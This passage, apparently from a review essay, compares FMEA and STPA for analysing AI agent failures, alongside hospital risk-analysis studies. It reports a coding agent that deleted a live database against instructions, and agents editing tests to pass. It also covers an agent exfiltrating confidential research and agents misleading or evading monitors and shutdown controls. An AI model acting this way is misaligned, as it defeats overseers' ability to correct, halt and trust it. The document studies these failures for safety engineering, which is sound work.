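Hospitals have tried linking an FMEA to reports of what goes wrong. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The department had already identified 23 failure modes in its standard radiotherapy process, from admitting a patient to delivering the treatment. The researchers put these on reporting screens as buttons and added another button for new issues. Staff could report anonymously and marked each event as an adverse event, a near miss or an inconvenience.

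In 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the FMEA. The researchers matched 91 of these to 11 of the existing failure modes and derived 16 new failure modes from the other 42. A team from several professions reviewed the new ones before adding them to the list, which grew from 23 to 39. The additions mattered too, as their RPNs were statistically indistinguishable from those of the original failure modes. The highest RPN among them, 320, was for a clerk who mistypes a returning patient's details and creates a second record, so that doctors may overlook earlier radiation. Another addition concerned a learned system, a research model that could mark healthy tissue as a tumour.

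Reports were much less useful for correcting the ratings. The researchers used a sequential test, which compares the existing occurrence rating with the next one up as reports come in. If the two ratings correspond to rates λ₀ and λ₁, and staff submit *k* reports in time *t*, the test calculates:

likelihood ratio = (λ₁ / λ₀)ᵏ × exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀)*t*)

At their chosen error levels, they would raise a failure mode's occurrence rating once the reports were about nine times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. This happened for only one failure mode, a missing or incorrect outline of an organ that the radiation should avoid. Staff reported it 68 times, and after ten months its occurrence rating went from 3 to 4. The department responded with clearer procedures, better templates and training.

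Twelve of the original failure modes did not appear in any report, but Kornek and colleagues never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports could mean either that the failure was rare or that staff had not reported it. They suspected underreporting in their own department because another radiotherapy service had recorded about twice as many errors per treatment session. They acknowledge this weakness openly, although two of them have a patent pending on part of the software.

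The trial is good evidence that a running record can reveal important failure modes that experts missed. Of the 31 relevant near misses, 14 matched no failure mode on the original list. A company using an AI agent could count failures from logs without relying on busy staff to report them, but someone would still have to decide which logged events are failures.

### Failure modes from agent logs

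Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for systems in which several language models work together. Their raw material was traces, records of the messages and actions in a task. Six experts took part in the analysis, and the list came from 150 traces. The researchers used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which analysts label what they see and group the labels, without starting from fixed categories. They arrived at 14 failure modes:

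| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

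To see whether people could apply the list consistently, they had annotators label 15 traces separately and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reused the 14 modes, cites an accuracy of 94% for the same labelling. Together, these two figures imply that chance would produce about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is this high because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a rater can often be right by answering "absent".

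A high kappa means that raters use the categories consistently, but the list could still omit an important failure. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. Some entries are also as broad as guide words. For example, an edited test could go under "disobeying the task" or "checking incorrectly". But a list drawn from traces comes with examples of each failure, which a team can use to write more specific rows.

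The traces can also help a team decide which row to work on. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. It separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode in every model tested, so it would be a sensible place to start. Counts of finer causes deserve less trust. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several AI judges the same outputs and definitions, and they still disagreed about why agents had failed.

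Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by changing the agents' design. This improved task success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, but some failure modes remained.

A list of failures from one kind of system may not fit another. In the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. These agents have no common conversation to lose or restart, so some of the 14 modes cannot arise. They can fail in other ways, for example when an agent doesn't discover that another has the ability it needs.

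The choice of record matters even more. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and fixes by software developers from 40 public projects for building or running agents. They sampled 385 faults and sorted them into 34 types. Two of the researchers sorted the faults in batches of 25 and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper reports kappa, a measure of agreement, for choosing the projects (0.32 at first, then 0.83 after the researchers refined the criteria) and for classifying them (0.86), but not for sorting the faults. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered.

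Most of the faults would be familiar to any programmer, such as incompatible software versions, badly formatted data and errors that a program fails to report. Odd behaviour by the agent made up only 6.8% of the symptoms, probably largely because of how Shah and colleagues chose their sample. They used closed reports and accepted changes, so a problem that nobody could fix was unlikely to be included. And if a coding agent edits a test, the software running the agent may have worked as designed, so the developer has no fault to report to that project. A company that built its table from these records would be well prepared for crashes but not for an agent that finishes its task in the wrong way.

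### An audit agent with planted errors

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used an FMEA to sort what automatic monitors find while an agent works. The agent, an early version of a system for auditors, searched a company's documents for liabilities missing from the accounts. The test was synthetic, and four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a monitoring company.

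The researchers generated 120 bundles of ten related documents, such as invoices, shipping records and bank statements, each for a fictional manufacturer. They left 20 bundles clean and planted one error in each of the other 100. The error was a total that did not add up, a quantity or supplier that differed between two documents, or a set of dates that were out of sequence. The errors ranged from easy to very hard to spot. The agent also processed a clean version of each bundle that had an error, which made 220 runs in all.

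The agent had two known faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. As a result, it never reported an error in any bundle. To find out what monitors could detect from the records of such a system, the researchers used simple rules and statistical checks. One check flagged a run if the agent had extracted unusually little information compared with other runs.

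The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The sorting system sent 10,210 of them to automatic tracking and 243 to people, which would cut the number people have to read by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 arose because the simulator counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system, so in every run a monitor checked for 20 documents and found ten. Only the other 23 concerned the agent itself. The system sorted findings by a suggested severity set in advance for each monitor. The experiment therefore shows that the system followed these severity labels, but gives little evidence that the labels were right.

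Boston and colleagues had expected variation in the findings to reveal which bundles contained errors. Instead, runs with a planted error were indistinguishable from clean ones. An agent that misreads every document in the same way will produce the same findings whether or not a total adds up:

P(finding | planted error) = P(finding | clean bundle)

When these probabilities are equal, a finding provides no information about the error. Boston and colleagues conclude that companies should start monitoring early and repair the large faults first. They expect that fixing how the agent reads documents will cut one monitor's findings from about 46 per run to almost none, after which monitors might pick up smaller errors. They have not tested this yet, but it is plausible, and it is a good reason to return to the table after every repair, since a large fault can hide others.

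They also changed the ratings. Their version of FMEA combines severity and probability with exposure, which is how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, and leaves out detection. Omitting detection makes some sense for a table built from findings, because a monitor has already caught everything in it, but the monitors did not catch the planted errors. In a traditional worksheet, the team could give such an error a detection rating of 10 to warn that the existing checks would probably miss it. An exposure rating cannot show this. The experiment also did not test the new combination, since the sorting used severity alone. Boston and colleagues considered probability and exposure impossible to estimate without a real deployment.

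### When the first failure is severe

Critics of a running record can object that some failures are too serious to be listed only after they happen. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Adding a row to the list afterwards could at most protect later customers.

Ordinary testing may not expose such a failure first. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* independent tests is:

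P(seen in testing) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

Reliability growth works best on frequent failures, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have a less than 10% chance of revealing it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, they can expect the failure about 100 times.

Defenders reply that the first instance of a failure need not be a disaster, because tests and near misses can supply a less harmful one. The Erlangen hospital recorded 32 near misses and only six adverse events. The second patient record, the new row with the highest RPN, came up seven times, all as near misses.

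The public record for AI agents is less reassuring. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents and other autonomous systems. Of these, 285 were weaknesses that someone disclosed responsibly or that researchers demonstrated, and only five had harmed anyone. Another 92 were failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those had caused harm. Security researchers evidently do find many kinds of attack before they do harm, but the public usually hears about failures without an attacker only after the harm has occurred.

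Failures that involve no attacker and do little harm may still be common. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, stress that the catalogue reflects what people choose to publish and cannot give failure rates. A company has little reason to announce that its agent almost deleted a database. Its own logs may contain many such near misses, as the hospital's did once somebody asked for them. Tests could also reveal more of these failures than they do now. When Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, they found that every case involved an attacker's instructions. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

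Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers look for rare failures by running many more tasks than usual, corrupting the inputs or making the surroundings harsher. For the coding agent, they might write two tests that contradict each other, so that no honest repair can pass both, and see whether the agent reports the contradiction or edits a test. They could also give it a copy of a database and a task it could finish faster by deleting the data. Such tests do not measure how often a failure will occur in normal use, but they can help the team find it and add it to the table before it harms a customer. To design them, the team has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to test for, even though it may never have seen the agent cause one.

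## The view that analysis should start from losses and control

Some safety engineers begin with the outcomes a company cannot accept, then look for ways in which the people and programs that control a system could let those outcomes happen. The theory behind this approach comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its main procedure is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

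### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook on STPA. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors on the legs would signal the landing, but they were so sensitive that they also gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software should not have been running yet. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

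The legs, the sensors and the computer had all done what their specifications required. Thomas (2025) writes in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the safety assessment relied on failure-based methods, including FMEA with a criticality analysis, and overlooked the lack of a requirement for the software to keep the engines on unless the sensors were currently indicating a landing.

The handbook also describes a less damaging case. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device and the local ferries both worked, but the ferries' motion disabled the cars on board, and nobody could drive them off.

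Leveson argues that FMEA and similar methods take a system apart, work out how each part can fail, and put the results back together. This is reasonable if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole and the parts do not affect each other through feedback loops. These conditions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment, but often fail for software and people. Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system within safe limits, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft apart. If every airline chose its own best schedule, aircraft with no faults might all try to land in Chicago at 5 pm. In her model, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a broken part is one of several reasons why control can be lost.

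The lander is stronger evidence against listing how parts fail than against listing how functions fail. One of the prompts in the Pentagon's 1980 standard was whether a function could operate too early, and an analyst who applied it to the engine shutdown would have identified the right failure. To prevent it, the analyst would still have had to work out how the legs, the sensors and the early start of the software interacted, and these were probably the responsibility of different specialists.

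### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent that an imaginary AI company uses internally. They based the company on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and gave it the usual safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent can reach. They wanted to know how people could still lose the ability to check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

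In STPA, analysts first name the losses. Carlucci and colleagues chose six: confidential information, the company's ethical and safety standards, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. The analysts then name the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control, so they treat the release as the hazard and try to prevent it. A hazard must describe the whole system, not one component, so "brake failure" does not qualify. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough.

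Carlucci and colleagues arrived at eight:

| Hazard | How many of the six losses it can cause |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | 5 |
| The company uses the agent's work without an effective independent check | 5 |
| Automated filters alone decide which monitoring data people see | 5 |
| The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | 6 |
| The agent has a task beyond those the company has validated it for | 4 |
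| The agent acts faster than people can notice and intervene | 5 |
| The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it | 4 |
| Other systems depend on the agent so much that the company cannot safely stop it or undo its work | 3 |

Analysts derive a constraint from each hazard by stating its opposite. The fourth hazard, for instance, gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match what the model can do. A second constraint requires the company to notice any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

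In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Its four levels, from top to bottom, are the safety team, the developer, the agent and the codebase. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The developer can also stop the agent, instruct it through a chat window and change its permissions. The agent is itself a controller, because it acts on the codebase by writing code and running commands.

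An arrow in the diagram means only that somebody can send a command. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that anyone will obey it. They also point out that drawing the structure alone can expose problems, such as a person who must make a decision but receives no information to base it on.

Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they examined AI companies' published safety frameworks with a related method for early designs. The frameworks mention the ability to pause or restrict a model but do not name anyone who holds it. They name an officer who can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no one who can withdraw it. The companies may well have people in these roles, but an outsider cannot check.

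### Four questions about each command

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask whether a hazard could result if somebody:

1. does not give the command
2. gives the command
3. gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
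4. ends it too soon or continues it for too long

For the safety team's command to stop the agent, Carlucci and colleagues answered as follows:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is producing harmful output and the safety team does not stop it |
| Given | The safety team stops an agent that is working normally |
| Too early or too late | The safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output |
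| Too short or too long | None, since stopping the agent is a single command with no duration |

A false alarm, as in the second entry, can make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command. Each entry includes a context because whether stopping an agent is safe depends on the situation. The questions are much like the guide words for an agent's actions. The main difference is that the analysts also apply them to the people supposed to keep the agent under control.

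Pairing each of the seven commands in the diagram with each of the four questions gives 28 combinations. Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions across 19 of them.

### Why a stop command comes too late

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of how an unsafe control action or a hazard could occur. Thomas divides them into four classes. In the first class, the controller has correct information and still acts unsafely. In the second, the controller's information is wrong, late or missing. In the third, the controller gives the right command but it does not get through properly. In the fourth class, the command arrives but the system does not respond as expected.

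Carlucci and colleagues found several scenarios in which the safety team stops the agent too late. The team may recognise the danger at once but need further approval under company procedure before it can act. The warning may be waiting in a queue or buried in routine data. Or the team may stop the agent, but only after automated systems have picked up the harmful code and passed it on.

A stop command is in time only if three delays add up to less than the time the harm takes:

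*t*(warning) + *t*(decision) + *t*(command) < *t*(harm)

In one of the company accounts that Carlucci and colleagues relied on, review begins after a delay of about 30 minutes. Suppose the warning takes that long, approving a stop command takes another 20 minutes, and the command itself takes one. The agent then stops after 51 minutes. If the company's release system sends new code to customers within 15 minutes, the command is 36 minutes late. Without the approval step, it would still be 16 minutes late. The company would do better to hold back the agent's code until the monitors have caught up, or to slow the agent down. Carlucci and colleagues include both measures among their constraints.

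In this example the monitor and the release system both work, and the safety team follows its procedure. Leveson and Thomas therefore insist on complete scenarios. They warn that an analyst who only lists factors such as "feedback is delayed" will miss how the factors combine, and will be back to doing an FMEA of single failures.

### The agent as a controller

The analysts ask the same four questions about the agent's own commands. The unsafe control actions that Carlucci and colleagues list include writing code with security holes, running commands that go beyond the task, and continuing to write code after the developer has cancelled the task. These entries describe what the agent does and when. The analysts do not need to know how training changed the model's weights, because the action is equally unsafe whatever led to it.

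An agent that edits a failing test fits the seventh hazard in their table because it influences the tests the company uses to judge the agent's work. The matching constraint is that somebody other than the agent must set and maintain those tests. The constraint also covers an agent that writes new tests too lenient to catch its own mistakes, a problem nobody would find by looking for edited files.

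The fourth step does consider causes. For the first class of scenario, Thomas tells analysts to ask why the controller would make this decision when its information is correct. They can ask experts, who needed less than 15 minutes in one real project. They can also go systematically through the parts of a controller, such as its responsibilities, decision rules and picture of the current situation. An engineer can do this for the lander's software, but a trained model has no separate component for each of these parts, so the answers are largely guesses. For example, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an agent may have learned to value finishing a task over obeying a signal to stop.

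This matters less than it might seem, because Thomas has analysts look for solutions before they work out detailed causes. For the lander, they could have started with a broad scenario in which the software shuts down the engines while the spacecraft is still in the air. That would have been enough to suggest a mechanical lock that keeps the engines on until the lander touches the ground, even if nobody had thought of the vibrating legs. Similarly, a company can prevent an agent from changing certain tests without first knowing why it might change them.

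*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to enforce some of these constraints. Engineers first use STPA to find the hazards, then apply information flow control, in which a program labels data and restricts where it can go. If an agent has read a customer's record with one tool, the program can prevent it from sending the contents outside the company with another. The method aims to guarantee that the constraints hold, rather than catch most violations.

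But many constraints are hard to turn into rules that a program can apply. "The agent must not write code with security holes" follows directly from the analysis, yet no program can recognise every security hole. STPA gives the company a clear requirement but no method for meeting it, a weakness it shares with broad FMEA rows.

### A shutdown that interferes with business

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined an agent that runs experiments for researchers inside an AI company. The agent works with confidential code, and nobody knows how far to trust it. Other researchers had sketched a safety case for the agent, and Mylius used STPA to look for causes of harm that it missed. The analysis focused on one loss, confidential research leaving the company.

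One of the unsafe control actions is that the safeguards team delays shutting down the agent after it has tried to send data out. In the accompanying scenario, the monitoring works and the team detects the attempt. But the agent is in the middle of important research and competitors are close behind, so the company lets it finish under closer observation, and the agent tries again and succeeds.

Mylius identifies four causes. The company's commercial goals conflict with its security rules. The team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough. The security staff have no authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist. The decision-makers underestimate the harm from a leak compared with the harm from a delay. Mylius also notes that giving in once would set a precedent for overriding the rules again.

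A company could prevent a late shutdown by deciding in advance who can order one and by making sure that research managers cannot overrule that person. A better model of the agent's failures or a more sensitive monitor would not prevent it. An FMEA team could have found the same weakness if it had treated the shutdown procedure as a function and asked how it might be late. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results, but argues that STPA is well suited to such problems because it "does not presuppose failure mechanisms" and includes people and organisations from the start.

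Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's records. The analysis therefore shows that the method can produce a plausible and useful scenario, but it doesn't show that such delays happen. Carlucci and colleagues also highlighted a late shutdown, but this adds little confirmation because they cite Mylius's work and thank Mylius for comments on their own.

### Reasons for setting FMEA aside

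Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods before choosing STPA. They rejected FMEA because it catalogues how individual components fail and is less suited to risks that arise from interactions between components. They rejected fault trees for a similar reason, and because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They also considered models that assign a probability to each step toward an accident, but these would need past cases to estimate rates from, and there has never been a catastrophic loss of control.

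Their objection applies fully to a part-by-part FMEA of a circuit. It is weaker against newer tables such as the one by Pan and colleagues, which covers weak human oversight and failures between agents. These tables lack a model of who controls what. An analyst can add a row for slow approval, but nothing in the table prompts them to compare the approval time with how quickly the release system acts.

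### Gradual drift

STPA is good at finding weaknesses in a control structure as designed. Carlucci and colleagues also wanted to know how a sound structure could deteriorate in everyday use, so they turned to the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions and record up to six things about each: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one affects the other. The analysts then ask what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its accepted range.

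The model of the coding agent has six functions. A developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, the company reviews and integrates the code, and monitors watch the agent's activity. In the background, one group supplies computers and another sets the rules. Setting the rules has the widest influence, because the same rules shape the developer's work, the agent's permissions, the review and the monitoring.

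The rules can loosen gradually, each time for a good reason. Staff grant exceptions so that work can continue. They delete monitoring alerts that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. These changes all weaken control because they respond to the same pressures, mainly the wish to work faster and growing trust in the agent.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a harmful change has to pass three independent safeguards, and each misses one in ten. The share that gets through all three is:

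0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each of the three safeguards comes to miss two in ten changes instead of one, the share that all three miss rises eightfold, from 0.001 to 0.2³ = 0.008. A manager who checked only one safeguard would see its misses double. If the safeguards also begin to miss the same kinds of change, the share will be higher still.

Carlucci and colleagues found three other patterns. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitors are still tuned to the old one. As the agent contributes more code, tests and documentation, its habits, including any mistaken ones, gradually become the standard for reviews and later tests of its work. Because the agent's explanation arrives with its code, a reviewer tends to check whether the code matches the explanation without first considering what the code should do. Even a careful reviewer with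 plenty of time could make this mistake.

These patterns are plausible, and the second is hard to avoid for any company that retrains its agent. But FRAM is meant to rest on observing how people really work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how people are supposed to work, so they cannot tell whether this drift is occurring anywhere. They also had to abandon the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, which is wrong for an AI agent. To their credit, they report two further patterns that they dropped, one because it was unrealistic with the safeguards in place and the other because it was ordinary software maintenance.

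A company could check for drift quite easily with its own data. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number of changes each reviewer handles, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the time from alert to intervention.

### Loss scenarios are also a list

Critics can object that STPA, like FMEA, calls for a list that nobody can complete. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios, found them too detailed to use, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. They call the result a set of candidates and warn that using a language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

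Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete". They are complete in the way a short set of guide words can be, but one of them, "giving the command is unsafe", covers almost as much as "wrong" does in an FMEA. For example, a single entry in the table by Carlucci and colleagues covers code with "security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content".

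The questions also cover only the commands that someone has drawn in the diagram, and an analyst can too readily leave a box empty. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, list no mistimed shell command, although an agent could easily run a release script before the tests have finished.

Thomas developed the four classes of scenario partly in response to such complaints. Users had told him that they liked the strict format for unsafe control actions, but that writing scenarios "feels ad-hoc". He reports that the stricter procedure is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but has more steps and takes longer to teach. An earlier set of his slides, *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, suggests that it may be possible to prove mathematically that the scenarios cover everything. Analysts could still miss scenarios within a class, because such a proof could show only that every scenario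 belongs to one of the classes.

A better reply is that STPA depends less on its list of scenarios than FMEA does on its list of failure modes. An FMEA table contains nothing about a failure mode that the team overlooked, whereas an STPA analysis that misses a scenario still includes the hazard and its constraint. For example, a rule that prevents an agent from deleting customer data works even if nobody at the company imagined why the agent would delete it. This advantage disappears when the company has no way to enforce the constraint, which is also when it most needs to know the scenario.

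### Different analysts, different results

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Their own tables show how much judgement is involved. They link the late stop command to three hazards, but not to the one that seems most obvious, an agent that acts faster than people can intervene.

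*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether analysts who repeated an assessment got the same results, and how well those results matched a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks of the three systems-based methods tested, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods, including FRAM, with a benchmark analysis of an imaginary workplace. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. This is encouraging, but only one analyst used each method, so the result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

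Language models could make the procedure more uniform. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and question. A language model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it cannot skip a combination. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of this range presumably reflects differences between the systems, but the language model also chooses how to draw the control structure, and a diagram with twice as many commands has twice as many entries to fill.

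Some disagreements are only about wording. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared the results of different models, their program reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. They later found that the share of items that agreed was 43 to 61 percentage points higher when they matched meanings rather than words. Human analysts may likewise agree more than their documents suggest.

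In reply to the charge of subjectivity, Mylius says that expert judgement may be the best method available when data are scarce and the consequences could be severe. Carlucci and colleagues say that the methods still rely on judgements but make them open to inspection. This is a fair defence if somebody does inspect them. A company could have two teams draw the control structure separately and compare the diagrams before going further.

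### Deciding what to fix first

An FMEA ranks its rows by RPN, though it may rank them badly. STPA has no equivalent of the RPN. Leveson and Thomas recommend that the people affected rank the losses, so that analysts can give each scenario the priority of the loss it traces back to. Mylius similarly suggests choosing the hazards of greatest concern and writing scenarios only for those.

Starting from losses works well when different hazards lead to different losses. In the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, they mostly lead to the same ones. Seven of the eight hazards can cause a company to lose human control over its code, and all eight can damage its reputation. A company that considered either loss the worst would still not know whether to begin with excessive permissions or slow monitoring.

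Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings. They had no data on how often the problems occur or how much damage they do, and thought that estimates from public documents would create "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to companies with their own incident records. Some companies have such records. OpenAI, for example, reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months from its monitoring of internal coding agents.

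Leveson has a more basic reason to distrust rankings by likelihood. She reports that real projects have often dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely, only for STPA to find reasonable ways for them to occur. Because STPA is a worst-case method, analysts keep an unsafe control action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work. This protects against wishful thinking, but a small company with 22 unsafe control actions and two engineers has to choose which to address first, and it will still estimate likelihoods to do so, perhaps without writing them down.

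The analysis itself also takes time, but Mylius cites a trial at Google to show that the amount can be modest. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is hard to check, and Thomas, one of the trial's two authors, has an interest in the method's success. But if the benefit was anything like that large, five months of part-time work is a small effort for a company that depends on its agents.

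### An agent that works against the controls

FRAM rests on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues recognise that this would not hold for an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid its monitors, but reply that none of their four patterns requires such an agent. Reviewers can become overloaded and exceptions can accumulate even when the agent does not intend to exploit either. Repairing these weaknesses would also hinder an agent that did intend to exploit them, but the calculation with three safeguards would no longer apply, because such an agent could act when the safeguards were weaker than average.

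STPA can accommodate an adversary more easily. At each point in the control loop, Leveson and Thomas add the question of whether somebody could have caused the problem on purpose. In their aircraft example, the brakes may fail to engage because a sensor reports the wrong wheel speed, and an attacker could have falsified that report.

A coding agent may be both the attacker and the source of the report. The safety team learns what the agent is doing partly from its own explanations, and one of Carlucci and colleagues' general scenarios is a source of feedback that gives a false impression. The analysis can at least show a company which decisions depend on such information. If the decision to stop the agent rests mainly on the agent's description of its work, the company needs another source, such as a file-change log that the agent cannot alter.

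## How much of what goes wrong do failure lists capture?

Some hospitals have compared their FMEAs with reports of what went wrong. These comparisons test how complete a failure list is when people designed the work step by step and no learned model is involved.

### Two antibiotics

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two FMEA teams at large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers searched the trust's incident database for the three years to January 2009 and found 22 incidents within the scope of the analyses.

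Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. When the teams met in 2009, they overlooked omitted doses even though these had already occurred several times in their own hospitals.

The teams' probability ratings also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days appeared in the database as "rare".

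This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records, so the teams may have been closer to the truth than the database. The two sets of probability ratings also had a high correlation, 0.77. It was not statistically significant, but a correlation that high can only fall short of significance when very few failures are compared. Underreporting also makes the 59% uncertain, since staff may report some types of failure much more readily than others.

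### Two lists for one process

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an essay for medical laboratories, gives figures from an earlier comparison of the same two teams. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams did not agree on any of the top five. One team listed 21 causes and the other listed 32, but they shared only 10.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many failure modes neither team found, using a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Here, one team found 17 of the 50 failure modes that the other team found, or 34%. If it found the same share of all the failure modes there were, then:

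total ≈ (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed about 83 different failure modes, which would leave about 64 that neither thought of. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure mode was equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher. But two teams may also describe the same failure so differently that a researcher counts it twice, which makes the estimate too high.

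Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried to remove most of the differences between teams. They held two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and used the same facilitators and diagram of the work. One group did a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other worked through "what if" questions and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list had much in common with the risks the service already knew about from investigations, interviews and board meetings.

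The small overlap is striking because sharing facilitators should have made the lists more alike. However, whether a list contains a failure can depend on how broadly someone has worded the row. Two researchers who independently judged which risks matched agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.48, and then added a category for partial matches. For example, "Unaware of patient transport needs" on one list partly matched a failure to identify any special requirement on the other.

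### Lung radiotherapy

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at an English cancer centre. Gilmore drafted a list, and a team of seven revised it to 36 failure modes. In two years, during which the centre treated 750 patients, staff reported 38 incidents. The list covered 25 of them and missed 13:

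| Incidents outside the list | Number |
|---|---|
| Delays in the process | 6 |
| Problems with appointment times | 3 |
| Weekly images that staff did not take | 2 |
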